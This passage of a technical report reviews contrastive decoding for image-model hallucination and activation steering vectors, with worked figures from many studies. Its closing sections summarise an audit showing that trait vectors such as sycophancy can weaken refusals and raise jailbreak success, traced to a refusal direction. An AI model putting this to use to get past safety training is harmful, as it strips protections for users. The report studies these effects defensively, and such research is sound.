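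Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, tested the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on the noisy pictures alone. It answered "yes" 28.2% of the time, compared with 39.2% for the real pictures on the same kind of questions. Noise therefore made "yes" less likely, but the method needs noise to make "yes" more likely in order to correct a false "yes". Yin and colleagues suggest that the model stops seeing objects as noise increases. When they asked it to count the uncut fruits in a picture, its answer fell from four to three, two and zero as they added noise.

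Subtracting a bias towards "no" pushes the answers towards "yes". The next table shows the effect under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely token.

| Questions | Decoding | "Yes" answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | Greedy | 39.2% | 87.1% |
| COCO, random | VCD | 46.4% | 88.6% |
| GQA, adversarial | Greedy | 54.0% | 80.9% |
| GQA, adversarial | VCD | 63.3% | 78.0% |

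The correct share of "yes" answers is 50%. The push toward "yes" moved the model closer to that share on the first set and further from it on the second, which uses pictures from another collection. On most of the POPE sets, the model gives too few "yes" answers before the push, so the push tends to help.

To see whether a push alone could produce such gains, Yin and colleagues built two sham methods. One added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changed the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close. Neither used a second picture. These are the accuracies on the random COCO questions:

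| Method | LLaVA-1.5, 7B | LLaVA-1.5, 13B | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.1% | 86.7% | 85.9% |
| VCD | 88.6% | 89.2% | 87.7% |
| Added prompt | 87.6% | 90.2% | 87.3% |
| Close calls become "yes" | 89.6% | 90.0% | 88.2% |

The shams correct some errors because any shift toward "yes" helps a model that answers "no" too often. They do this without isolating the model's tendencies, so VCD's similar gains aren't evidence that VCD isolates them.

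### The filter

VCD combines the subtraction with contrastive decoding's filter, which drops any token less than a tenth as likely as the top one. Leng and colleagues mostly compared this combination with ordinary random sampling.

An example from Yin and colleagues shows why this comparison is misleading. A model gives "no", the right answer, a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Sampling therefore gives the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. The filter's cutoff is 9.12%, so it removes "yes" and the model always answers correctly without any subtraction.

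When Yin and colleagues added only the filter to sampling, accuracy on the GQA questions rose by 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points across three models and three sets of questions. The full method gained 1.3 to 2.8 points. The filter alone accounted for most of the gain (52% to 93%), but not always the "nearly all" that they claim. On the random COCO questions, it accounted for only 1.8 of the 4.2 points for the smaller LLaVA model. The push towards "yes" could explain much of the rest, since the model says "yes" too rarely on those questions.

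The push can't help in the same way when a model writes captions. With greedy decoding, 21.6% of captions mentioned at least one absent object, and VCD raised this to 25.4%.

### Replacing the difference with a constant or noise

*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) repeats the comparison with LLaVA-1.5 and two newer models, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. It also tests SID, whose reference uses only the parts of the picture that the model attends to least. For 500 COCO pictures, the table shows the share of captions that mention at least one object not in the picture.

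| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Sampling with filter only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding did best on every model. The filter alone also beat both subtraction methods, except on LLaVA-1.5, where it did not beat SID. Bendre and colleagues cite LLaVA-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, as further support. Greedy decoding also beat sampling there, but they report no scores for the subtraction methods.

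Two further controls replaced VCD's difference with something meaningless. The first used LLaVA-1.5's answers to 9,000 POPE questions and replaced the difference for each question with the average over all the questions, a constant push of 1.23 towards "yes". Accuracy rose from 85.04% with VCD to 86.48% with the constant, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding. The constant contains no information about any particular picture, so if VCD had been picking out hallucinations, this replacement should have made the answers worse.

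The same replacement raised SID's accuracy from 85.89% to 86.43% and lowered ICD's from 85.04% to 84.93%. ICD uses the model's output after a misleading instruction as its reference.

The second control used captions from LLaVA-1.5. Bendre and colleagues kept the filter but replaced the differences with random numbers that had the same average and spread. The share of captions mentioning objects not in the image fell from 57.2% to 51.4% for VCD and from 51.8% to 51.5% for SID. The filter alone gave 53.4%, about two points higher than with random numbers. Random numbers have no obvious way of improving a caption, so gaps of that size in this test are probably chance. VCD's gap of almost six points is less likely to be chance.

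Bendre and colleagues also tested directly whether VCD treats false answers differently from true ones. On average, it pushed LLaVA-1.5's 257 false "yes" answers further towards "yes" by 3.32 and its 3,453 true ones by 3.60. It strengthened 96.5% of the false answers. The test could detect a selective effect one twenty-fourth the size of VCD's average push.

### Where the two studies differ

Both studies find that VCD pushes LLaVA-1.5 towards "yes" and that its advantage over sampling mostly disappears when it is compared with greedy decoding. Across all the COCO questions, VCD's accuracy is 85.6% and greedy decoding's is 85.5% in the figures from Yin and colleagues. Bendre and colleagues report 85.0% for VCD and 85.5% for greedy decoding.

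The two studies' results differ for SID, which does slightly worse than greedy decoding in the first and slightly better in the second. Yin and colleagues also describe a push towards "yes" as a general effect of these methods. But Bendre and colleagues found that ICD made "yes" slightly rarer, at 40.0% instead of 41.3%, so the direction evidently depends on the reference.

Their explanations differ too. Yin and colleagues say that noise makes the model miss objects. Bendre and colleagues emphasise that the model can still partly detect whether an object is present in the noisy picture, so the subtraction cancels some of this information. Both can be true. The first would explain the average push, and the second would explain why the push is so unselective.

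Bendre and colleagues conclude that contrastive decoding does not reduce object hallucination, but one of their tests is stricter than it needs to be. For captions, they expect a working method to raise the scores of true objects and lower those of false ones. Only relative scores affect the choice of token, so raising true objects more than false ones would also help. Among the ten most likely tokens at each step, SID did this on average in all three models. On Qwen2.5-VL, it raised true objects by 0.565 and false ones by 0.225. VCD, which uses a noisy picture as its reference, favoured neither by much in LLaVA-1.5 and slightly favoured false objects in the other two models. The evidence is therefore stronger against using noisy pictures as a reference than against subtraction in general.

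### The case for the method

Leng and colleagues did include one test with greedy decoding, in which VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on random POPE questions from 87.1% to 88.5%. The model recognised more of the objects that were present (84.6%, up from 76.3%), but a smaller share of its "yes" answers were right (91.8%, down from 97.3%). These figures imply that it said "yes" to 7.6% of the questions about absent objects, up from 2.1%, so accuracy improved even though VCD increased the error it is meant to prevent.

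Their results for another model, InstructBLIP, look better. The share of its "yes" answers that were right rose from 81.7% to 88.6%, and it recognised as many of the objects in the images as before. Neither critical study tested this model. But the comparison was with sampling, so the filter, rather than the subtraction, may have caused the improvement.

*CONCOR* tested InstructBLIP without the filter, using 2,000 pictures and asking which of five listed objects was visible. VCD's subtraction favoured the right object over the wrong ones in only 33.9% of the questions, and accuracy fell from 47.2% to 41.2%. Other references did much better, as these results for LLaVA-1.5 show:

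| Reference | Favours the right object | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| Noisy picture (VCD) | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| Misleading instruction (ICD) | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| Least-attended parts (SID) | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| Most-attended parts (AvisC) | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

This is the best evidence that subtraction can help, but here too the comparison is with sampling. Subtracting a reference that is merely less certain than the real picture's prediction would also seem to favour the right object. Suppose there are only two options, and the real picture gives the right object a score of 2 and the wrong one 1, while the reference gives them 1 and 0.5. With α = 1, the scores after subtraction are 3 and 1.5. Sampling would now pick the right object 82% of the time instead of 73%, but greedy decoding would have picked it anyway.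 AvisC also failed to improve captions in *CONCOR*'s tests, where 48.0% of captions contained a hallucination with AvisC and 46.4% did without it.

The best reference may also depend on the model and the task. *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (Lee, Tsai and Chiu, 2024) compares four references, including a picture edited to contain the object in question. If the object is absent from the real picture, adding it should make the model more inclined to say "yes", as the method requires. The edited picture was the most effective reference for InstructBLIP on two benchmarks, but it barely helped LLaVA-1.5 on POPE.

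Changing the reference can't fix every error if the anchor, the run on the real picture, is also at fault. *Contrast Where It Matters* (2026) argues that a model may rely on irrelevant parts of the real picture, and guides the model's attention in both runs. *RITUAL* (2024) also treats the visual input as a possible source of error, but it adds the scores from a randomly altered picture instead of subtracting them.

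Some newer papers include the controls that the early work lacked. *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026) reports results with greedy decoding. *LoopCD* (2026) applies subtraction to reasoning in text and tests a reference corrupted with noise. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (2025) still relies on sampling, although it appeared after the first critique.

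These studies all concern factual errors, so they don't show that subtraction fails against toxic text. DExperts trains its anti-expert on toxic comments, so there is less doubt that the subtracted predictions contain the fault. Even then, a better score wouldn't prove that the anti-expert had isolated toxicity, and the same controls would be useful.

### Losing the ability to say "I don't know"

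A reference can also contain behaviour that the developer wants to keep. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Contrast*, asked nine models to name dishes in photographs. With VCD, the models declined to answer only 3 times in 21,816 responses, regardless of their level of uncertainty.

Telling the model in both runs to admit uncertainty was not enough. The instruction usually had a stronger effect with the noisy picture than with the real one, so the subtraction removed some of the model's caution. When the filter used predictions made without the instruction, it also discarded the first token of "unknown" in every case examined.

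Their repair puts the instruction only in the anchor and applies the filter to that prediction:

score = z(real, with instruction) + α × [z(real) − z(noisy)]

The subtraction can then no longer cancel the instruction's effect, though it can still favour an answer over "unknown". Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested their method on questions that blind people had asked about their own photographs, crediting both correct answers and justified refusals to guess. It beat the best existing alternative for each model by an average of 7.41 percentage points. It took 1.41 times as long as VCD with the instruction in both runs, because it needs a third prediction.

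## What does a steering vector leave in place?

A steering vector is the same in every conversation, so in the trait formula w × (t − r) becomes a fixed amount. If the vector takes away 3 units of flattery, an activation with 3 units ends up with none, and one with 8 units keeps 5. (This assumes that the vector contains nothing but flattery; the next section looks at what else it can pick up.)

A developer can't predict how often a model will flatter someone from the amount of flattery in an activation alone. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for predicting this frequency in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*.

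### A constant shift in log-odds

The odds of a behaviour are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% means odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, while 90% means odds of 9 and log-odds of about 2.2. According to Bigelow and colleagues, a steering vector of a given strength changes the log-odds by the same amount for every prompt, as long as the strength stays within a working range.

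Suppose the change is −3, which divides the odds by about 20:

| Baseline probability | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −3 | 5% |
| 90% | 2.2 | −0.8 | 31% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 1.6 | 83% |

The same vector nearly eliminates the behaviour in the first row and barely affects it in the last. An average can hide this difference. If a developer tests 100 prompts, 80 with a baseline of 50%, 15 with 90% and 5 with 99%, the vector lowers the average rate from 58% to 13%, but the model still shows the behaviour 83% of the time on the last five. Those five prompts account for a third of the remaining failures and are the ones an attacker would look for.

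The rule follows from the linear representation hypothesis, which is the assumption that an activation is a sum of directions, one for each concept, with each direction multiplied by the amount of its concept present. If the directions barely overlap, a simple classifier can read off the amount x of one concept, and the log-odds of that concept are a × x + b, where a and b are constants. Adding m copies of the direction turns x into x + m, so the log-odds change by a × m. This change does not depend on the original amount x, which remains in the sum.

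### How well the rule fits

To test the rule, Bigelow and colleagues asked language models whether they would say certain statements. The answers could match one of five personas: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic or convinced that life has no meaning. "Yes" was the persona's answer to half the questions and "no" to the other half. The researchers steered with vectors at 33 strengths from −10 to 10, and they also put between 0 and 128 example answers in the persona's style into the prompt. Their full formula is

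log-odds = b + a × m + c × Nᵏ

Here b is the baseline, m is the steering strength and N is the number of examples. The constants c and k describe how quickly the examples take effect, and k is below 1 because each new example adds less than the one before. In Bayesian terms, steering changes the prior odds of the persona and the examples supply evidence for it.

The researchers fitted the four constants using some of the steering strengths and predicted the model's behaviour at the others. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.97 or 0.98 for Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B.

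This is good evidence for a constant shift, because the examples in the prompt raised the baseline from a low level to almost 100%, and a single value of *a* fitted the whole range. But the formula describes averages over 100 randomly chosen prompts at each setting. Bigelow and colleagues note that it fits these averages better than the raw data, so the shift for an individual prompt may well be larger or smaller than predicted. The fit was also looser (0.87) for traits the model already tends to show, such as an interest in science or music. Those traits responded to steering roughly as expected, but strong baselines matter most for safety.

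*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis, suggests a more direct check. For each input, it compares the logits for the wanted and unwanted answers with and without steering, then counts the inputs where steering lowers the wanted answer's logit relative to the unwanted answer's. If the shift were constant, that count would be zero.

The formula also implies that a user can outweigh a steering vector by adding examples. With invented values of b = −2, c = 1 and k = 0.5, an unsteered model reaches even odds of adopting the persona after 4 examples, since −2 + √4 = 0. A steering shift of −3 raises the number to 25, since −5 + √25 = 0. The vector's effect stays fixed, while the evidence in the prompt grows as the user adds examples. In the experiments, the formula predicted the number of examples needed for even odds well (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97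 in the three smaller models). After many examples, Llama 3.1 8B gave the persona's answer nearly every time at every steering strength in the working range.

### Steering as reweighting

Taimeskhanov and colleagues reached a similar rule by studying individual tokens. In their simplified language model, steering with strength α gives

new probability of a token ∝ baseline probability × e^(α × M)

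M for a token is its average log probability over the positive examples in the contrast set minus its average log probability over the negative examples. This is the DExperts calculation with two sets of examples in place of the expert and anti-expert. The calculation still starts from the unsteered model's probability, and the vector only supplies the factor that multiplies it.

If a token is typically ten times as likely after the positive examples as after the negative ones, M is the logarithm of 10, about 2.3. Steering away from the behaviour at α = −1 then divides the token's weight by 10, whether its probability started at 1% or 99%. The factor is never zero, so no finite strength can rule a token out. Between two tokens, the log-odds change by α times the difference between their values of M, which is the same constant shift as before, derived here without reference to personas or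 beliefs.

As in DExperts, a token that is equally likely on both sides of the subtraction keeps its weight. In the simplified model, this includes every token of a concept that appears in neither set of texts. For instance, a vector built from insulting and polite texts would not reduce the weight of threats if neither set contained any.

The reweighting formula depends on two assumptions. The first is that the model converts a text into one list of numbers and gets its logits from that list by simple multiplication and addition, without the further layers of a real model. The second is that training was perfect, so the model's predictions exactly match the frequencies in its training data.

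Taimeskhanov and colleagues need a third assumption to show that steering favours the right tokens. They divide the vocabulary into a separate set for each concept, and assume that every text belongs to a single concept and makes that concept's tokens more likely. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since real texts mix concepts and abstract ideas rarely match a fixed list of words.

Their tests on real models covered twelve concepts, including joy, lying and sycophancy, and eleven models with between 9 million and 8 billion parameters. They checked the formula's consequences instead of measuring the exponential factor itself, including that the probability of a concept should follow an S-shaped curve as the strength increases. To estimate that probability, they sampled 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts at every strength and used a judge model to decide whether the concept was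 present.

The curves were mostly S-shaped, but the appendix describes this prediction as only "more often true than false". It failed more often when the researchers steered early layers, and the curves were less clean for lying than for joy. In one case, the judge had wrongly counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as signs of evil, and giving it a more precise instruction removed much of the discrepancy. The results support the general shape of the theory but don't establish how closely a real model follows the formula for any particular token.

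### Where the working range ends

A developer can't make up for a strong baseline just by increasing the steering strength. In Llama 3.1 8B, Bigelow and colleagues found that the S-shaped curve held for strengths from −3 to 3 with the psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic personas, but only from −1.5 to 1.5 with the two nihilistic ones. These strengths are multiples of the steering vector, not shifts in the log-odds. Outside these ranges, the probability of the persona's answer moved towards 50%, even after many examples.

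Because "yes" matches the persona half the time, a model that ignored the questions would score 50%. Excessive steering against a persona could therefore raise the measured rate of persona-matching answers from 2% to 50% only because the model had stopped responding sensibly.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues' analysis of real transformers helps explain the collapse. A transformer rescales its activations to a standard size before computing logits. If the steering vector is far larger than the activation it is added to, the rescaled result is almost entirely the steering vector. They prove that, at very large strengths, the logits stop depending on the prompt at all, so the user's question loses its influence along with the baseline.

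Steering can break down suddenly as its strength increases. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, steered models in ordinary chat and as agents, which use tools to work through a task in several steps. When OLMo 2 7B worked as an agent, the measured effect of one vector reached 0.995 at a strength of 30 but had fallen to about zero at 43, because the model's output had become incoherent.

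Some models and concepts may have no working range. Bigelow and colleagues saw no clear effect in Phi-4-mini, and in the other models steering usually worked in only one layer or a few. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) links such failures to how a model stores a concept. Across 24 concepts, the strongest effect of steering correlated closely (0.86 to 0.90 in three models) with how easily the model's output stage could decode the concept from an activation. A model may store a concept in a form that no single direction captures, in which case a difference between two averages won't control it at any strength.

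### Choosing a strength for each prompt

Stronger steering does more harm to the model's general predictions, even within the working range. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that for small strengths this harm grows with the square of the strength, and their measurements on a million tokens of web text show the same U-shaped pattern around zero. In the example above, lowering the 99% case to 5% takes a shift of about −7.5 instead of −3. This is 2.5 times the strength, so it would do roughly six times the harm if the square rule still held.

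Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 ways of controlling two Gemma 2 models, including prompting and fine-tuning. As expected from the theory, stronger steering generally produced more of the intended effect and more side effects, such as less fluent or less relevant answers. Any steering method that had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt also caused more side effects overall. However, the study tested making models express concepts, and the balance between intended effect and side effects may be different when the aim is to suppress one.

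A single steering strength may not suit every prompt. *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) proves, in a simplified setting, that no constant strength works for both the most resistant example and some other example if the first needs more steering than the second can receive before its output degrades badly.

One repair is to measure the trait first. *RAPTOR* (2026) trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a trait's log-odds from an activation, and then uses a rule from an earlier method called GCAV to choose the strength. To reduce a trait, the rule is

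strength = the smaller of 0 and (target log-odds − current log-odds) ÷ size of the probe's weights

With a target of 5%, or log-odds of −2.9, the software would lower the log-odds by 2.9 for an activation at 50%, by 5.1 for one at 90% and by 7.5 for one at 99%. It would not correct an activation already at 3%. This corrects for the baseline directly if the probe is accurate and the model's later layers don't change the result. However, the prompts with the strongest baseline get the most steering, which may push them outside the working range.

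Pinto's results give another reason to measure the effect where the model will actually be used. He found the strength at which vectors meant to induce a behaviour had half their full effect:

| Model | In chat | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 33.0 | 20.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2,320 | 1,434 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 17.8 | 17.5 |

The numbers are comparable only within a row, because each model has its own scale. Llama needed more steering as an agent than in chat, while Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma needed less. Testing at only one strength can be misleading. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the effect as an agent was ten times the effect in chat at one strength and 0.84 times at another.

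A constant shift in the starting position of a model's activations can't account for everything that happens when the model moves to a new setting. An agent's long instructions could cause such a shift, but Pinto tested an explanation of this kind and rejected it because it didn't match the direction and size of the changes.

### When zero is not the ordinary level

A developer can remove a direction from the activation instead of subtracting a fixed amount. The software measures how far the activation extends along the steering vector and subtracts that much, leaving zero. This solves the problem of a strong baseline, but it assumes that zero means "none of this trait". *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* argues that this assumption is often false. Typical activations can lie far from zero, and models ordinarily show some degree of most behaviours.

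The paper's remedy is called affine concept editing. Let r⁺ and r⁻ be the average activations over the positive and negative examples, and r the steering vector, which is their difference. For an activation v, the three methods are:

- addition: v + α × r
- removal: v − (the part of v along r)
- affine editing: v − (the part of v along r) + (the part of r⁻ along r) + α × r

Affine editing removes the activation's component along r and replaces it with the average component from examples without the behaviour. Setting α to 0 keeps the component at that average, while setting it to 1 raises the component to the average for examples that show the behaviour.

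Take a harmless trait such as cheerfulness, and suppose that its level is 4 in ordinary text and 10 in cheerful text. The steering vector then has a length of 6. To bring cheerful text back to normal, a developer could subtract the vector once, remove the direction or use affine editing with α at 0:

| Starting level | Subtract 6 | Remove the direction | Affine editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
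| 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 14 | 8 | 0 | 4 |

Subtraction restores the ordinary level of 4 only for an activation that starts at exactly 10. It leaves the most cheerful text at 8 and pushes ordinary text down to −2. Removal sets every activation to 0, which may be gloomier than anything the model normally writes. Affine editing sets all three to 4.

Affine editing changes what this report calls the anchor, the level to which the software adds the difference. The anchor comes from the user's text under addition but from the negative examples under affine editing, so those examples are both anchor and reference for this one direction. A strong trait in the user's text no longer carries over into the result, but a trait in the negative examples does. If a model flatters everyone a little and the "ordinary" examples include that flattery, affine editing at α = 0 will restore it. A developer who wants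 less flattery has to choose a negative α. In the cheerfulness example, α = −2/3 would bring the level down to 0.

Affine editing also discards differences that may be useful. For example, a birthday card and a tax form would get the same value along the cheerfulness direction. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* recommends plain addition when a developer only wants to shift the model towards a behaviour.

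### What the tests found

The paper tested affine editing on ten models by using it to control whether they refused requests, with Llama 3 70B as the judge. If the setting α fully determined the behaviour, a model would refuse harmful and harmless requests equally often at any α. With addition, the two refusal rates in Llama 3 8B were far apart at some values of α, because the result still depended on what the prompt had contributed. Affine editing brought them much closer together. It also gave more consistent control than addition in the other models, although some of them were not fully controlled by any method.

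The results did not match the theory perfectly. In Llama 3 8B, the two rates came closest at settings of about −0.5 and 1.5, but the theory predicts 0 and 1. The vectors may have been inaccurate, or removing one direction may not have removed all the information about refusal. LEACE, a more sophisticated way of erasing that information, did not improve the results and often made them worse.

The most striking evidence for an offset came from Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Removing the direction completely made the model write strings of meaningless characters. Affine editing used the same direction but restored its ordinary level, and the text was coherent. The activations suggested that complete removal changed this model much more drastically than it changed Llama 2. The comparison covers only one model, but it isolates the offset well.

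Later work has done more to accept the reasoning behind affine editing than to confirm its advantage. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the method and agreed that complete removal ignores the level a trait normally has in harmless prompts. It also found that steering could make weakly aligned models safer with few extra refusals of harmless requests. But its main contribution was a new way to choose the steering direction, so this result doesn't show how much restoring the ordinary level helps.

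*SteeringSafety* (2025), a broader comparison by Siu, Crispino and colleagues, reports less favourable results. They tried to reduce social bias and false statements in three models, then divided the improvement on the target behaviour by the typical size of the unintended changes elsewhere. A higher ratio is better, and a negative one means the target behaviour got worse.

| Target and model | Addition | Removal | Affine editing |
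|---|---|---|---|
| False statements, Gemma 2 2B | 0.04 | −0.66 | −0.96 |
| False statements, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| False statements, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.24 | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| Bias, Gemma 2 2B | −0.41 | 5.22 | 2.00 |
| Bias, Llama 3.1 8B | 4.26 | 5.61 | 4.19 |
| Bias, Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.05 | 6.88 | 2.15 |

Affine editing was the best of the three methods only for false statements in Qwen. Removal did better against bias in every model. The high ratios for bias partly reflect small side effects, since no method closed more than a fifth of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one.

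The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ordinary level, because the researchers applied removal throughout the network but affine editing at only one layer. Removal may have done better on bias because it acted in more places. Testing this would require applying both methods at the same layer with the same direction, as in the RWKV test, but for traits other than refusal.

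## What else does a steering vector pick up from the examples it compares?

A steering vector meant to reduce flattery may also change how often the model refuses requests, how long its answers are or which answer letter it picks. This is because the vector is the difference between the average activations for the two halves of the contrast set, and subtraction removes only what both halves contain in equal amounts.

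Suppose a developer wants a friendlier model and collects friendly and unfriendly replies to the same questions. The friendly replies happen to be longer, and both kinds contain equally bad medical advice. In invented units:

| | Friendly replies | Unfriendly replies | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendliness | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Length | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Bad medical advice | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Adding this vector makes the model friendlier and more long-winded. The bad advice cancels out of the vector, so steering at any strength leaves bad advice at the anchor's level.

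Collecting more examples removes only the random differences between replies. If the replies differ in length at random, the average difference in length shrinks towards zero as the number of pairs grows, but if friendly replies are consistently longer, the average difference will still include 2 units of length after a million pairs. A wide gap between the two sets of replies isn't a sign of a good vector either. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested 50 behaviours and found almost no correlation (−0.045) between the size of that gap and how well steering worked.

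### Steering that works backwards

In the multiple-choice format of Panickssery and colleagues, the two examples in each pair differ only in the final answer letter. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested this format on 40 datasets with Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. Earlier studies had mostly reported averages, but this one measured, for each question, how much the logit of the trait's answer rose relative to that of the other answer as the steering strength increased. In several datasets, this difference fell for almost half the questions, so steering towards the trait made the model less inclined to show it on those questions.

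How well steering worked depended partly on the answer letter. Some vectors worked better when the trait's answer was A, and others when it was B. With yes/no answers, steering tended to work better when the trait's answer was "yes". Tan and colleagues had not expected either bias, because they had used each letter and each word equally often for the trait's answer.

Balancing how often A and B are the trait's answer may not balance their effects. Suppose the letters' activations differ by 3 units when A is the trait's answer and by 2 when B is. Averaging leaves (3 − 2) ÷ 2 = 0.5 units of "prefer A" in the vector. If the vector also contains 0.3 units of the trait, it favours the trait's answer by 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 when that answer is A, and by 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 when it is B. Steering then has the wrong effect on half the questions. This would fit the two clusters of questions that Tan and colleagues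 saw in some datasets that were hard to steer, but they didn't test this explanation, and in many datasets the letters and words left most of the variation unexplained.

Datasets that worked well in one model usually worked well in the other (rank correlation 0.77). Tan and colleagues conclude that success depends mostly on the dataset, though some traits may be hard to steer in any model.

### The model's own preferences

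A steering vector can also pick up which answers the model already rates as likely. If the model usually gives right answers a higher probability than wrong ones, then "right minus wrong" is also "likely minus unlikely". Yu, Li and colleagues separated correctness from likelihood in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (September 2026). They built two vectors by subtracting the activations for wrong answers from those for right answers, one using 80 pairs in which the model rated the right answer as more likely and the other using 80 pairs in which it rated the wrong answer as more likely.

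The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions in both models tested, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, on questions about science, social bias and safety. We would expect this if the model's preferences contribute more to the difference than correctness does. For example, if the first vector contains 1 unit of correctness and 3 of "likely", and the second contains 1 of correctness and −3 of "likely", their cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8.

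Yu and colleagues compared the real vectors in a two-dimensional projection that emphasises the largest differences, so the vectors may be less opposed than they look. An ordinary contrast set also mixes both kinds of question, so some of the preference cancels out.

Their probe experiments support the same explanation. They trained probes on pairs of *wrong* answers to science questions to pick the one to which the model gave the higher probability. On new questions, the probes for Qwen2.5-7B scored the right answer highest 78.0% of the time, although the training had included no right answers. Choosing the answer whose words had the highest average log-probability was correct only 50.0% of the time.

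The model's preferences also affect what a finished vector does. In Gemma-3-4B, a vector meant to favour right answers favoured whichever answer the model already preferred, so steering reinforced the errors it was supposed to correct. This doesn't fit the constant shift in log-odds described in the previous section, which would favour right answers on every question. But Yu and colleagues ran this test on only one small model.

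### Vectors that weaken refusals

For safety, the most important thing a vector can pick up by accident is a change in how readily the model refuses harmful requests. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, a March 2026 safety audit by Li and colleagues, tested six chat models: Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 3 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they built nine vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, none of which was explicitly about refusal. They then sent the models harmful requests from JailbreakBench, alone and inside two simple attack templates.

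Steering raised attack success by up to 57 percentage points and lowered it by up to 50, depending on the trait. The changes were usually under 15 points for plain requests but often over 30 under attack. In the Qwen family, larger models changed more than smaller ones.

A trait's name didn't reliably predict how its vector would affect attacks. The sycophancy vector made attacks more successful, which is unsurprising because a sycophantic model may be less likely to refuse. But vectors for coordinating with other AI systems and for opposing LGBTQ rights made attacks less successful. The vector for opposing LGBTQ rights also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests, so it made the model more reluctant in general rather than better at recognising harm.

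Li and colleagues traced these effects to a *refusal direction*, which is the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. They measured the cosine between each steering vector and this direction. Vectors that pointed against it made attacks more successful, and vectors that pointed along it made them less successful. The table shows how much of the variation in the vectors' effects this one number explained:

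| Model | Plain requests | First template | Second template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 66% | 2% | 88% |
| Llama 2 7B | 90% | 87% | 94% |
| Gemma 7B | 85% | 87% | 64% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92% | 85% | 88% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 61% | 91% | 98% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 84% | 88% | 91% |

The main text of the audit reports only the first template, where the cosine explained at least 85% of the variation in five models and almost none in the smallest. The other two columns suggest that the smallest model isn't a real exception. With the first template, steering changed that model's attack success by only 1.4 points on average, so there was little variation to explain. Each percentage comes from only nine vectors, but the pattern is consistent across models.

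### A leak through the difference

The weaker refusal comes entirely from the steering vector, not the anchor. Suppose a harmful request gives the anchor 5 units of refusal and the vector contains −2. The model has 5 units without steering, 5 − 2 = 3 at a strength of 1, and 5 − 3 = 2 at a strength of 1.5. The vector reduces refusal because its positive examples contain less refusal than its negative ones. For sycophancy, this difference may arise because declining to agree with someone resembles refusing a request.

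In the audit, reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect on attack success. If the unsafe behaviour came from the anchor, it would be there without steering, and reversing the vector wouldn't remove it. Correcting the anchor, as affine editing does, therefore wouldn't solve this problem.

When Li and colleagues removed the refusal component from the vector, the average change in attack success shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model, so that component probably doesn't account for the whole change.

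This modest improvement is consistent with the high percentages in the table. The cosine predicts which vectors do the most damage, but a vector that opposes one refusal direction may also oppose several related ones. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves several directions, and that later layers of the model may rebuild the removed part.

Overlap with refusal may not be the only cause. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Korznikov and colleagues in which even steering in random directions could break a model's safety training.

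### Contrast sets made from harmless requests

Xiong and colleagues tested steering vectors built only from harmless data. They built a "compliance" vector from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with the start of a helpful answer and the start of a refusal. This vector was meant to stop the model from refusing reasonable requests. They built another from instructions with and without a request for JSON (a structured data format), to make the model use that format more reliably.

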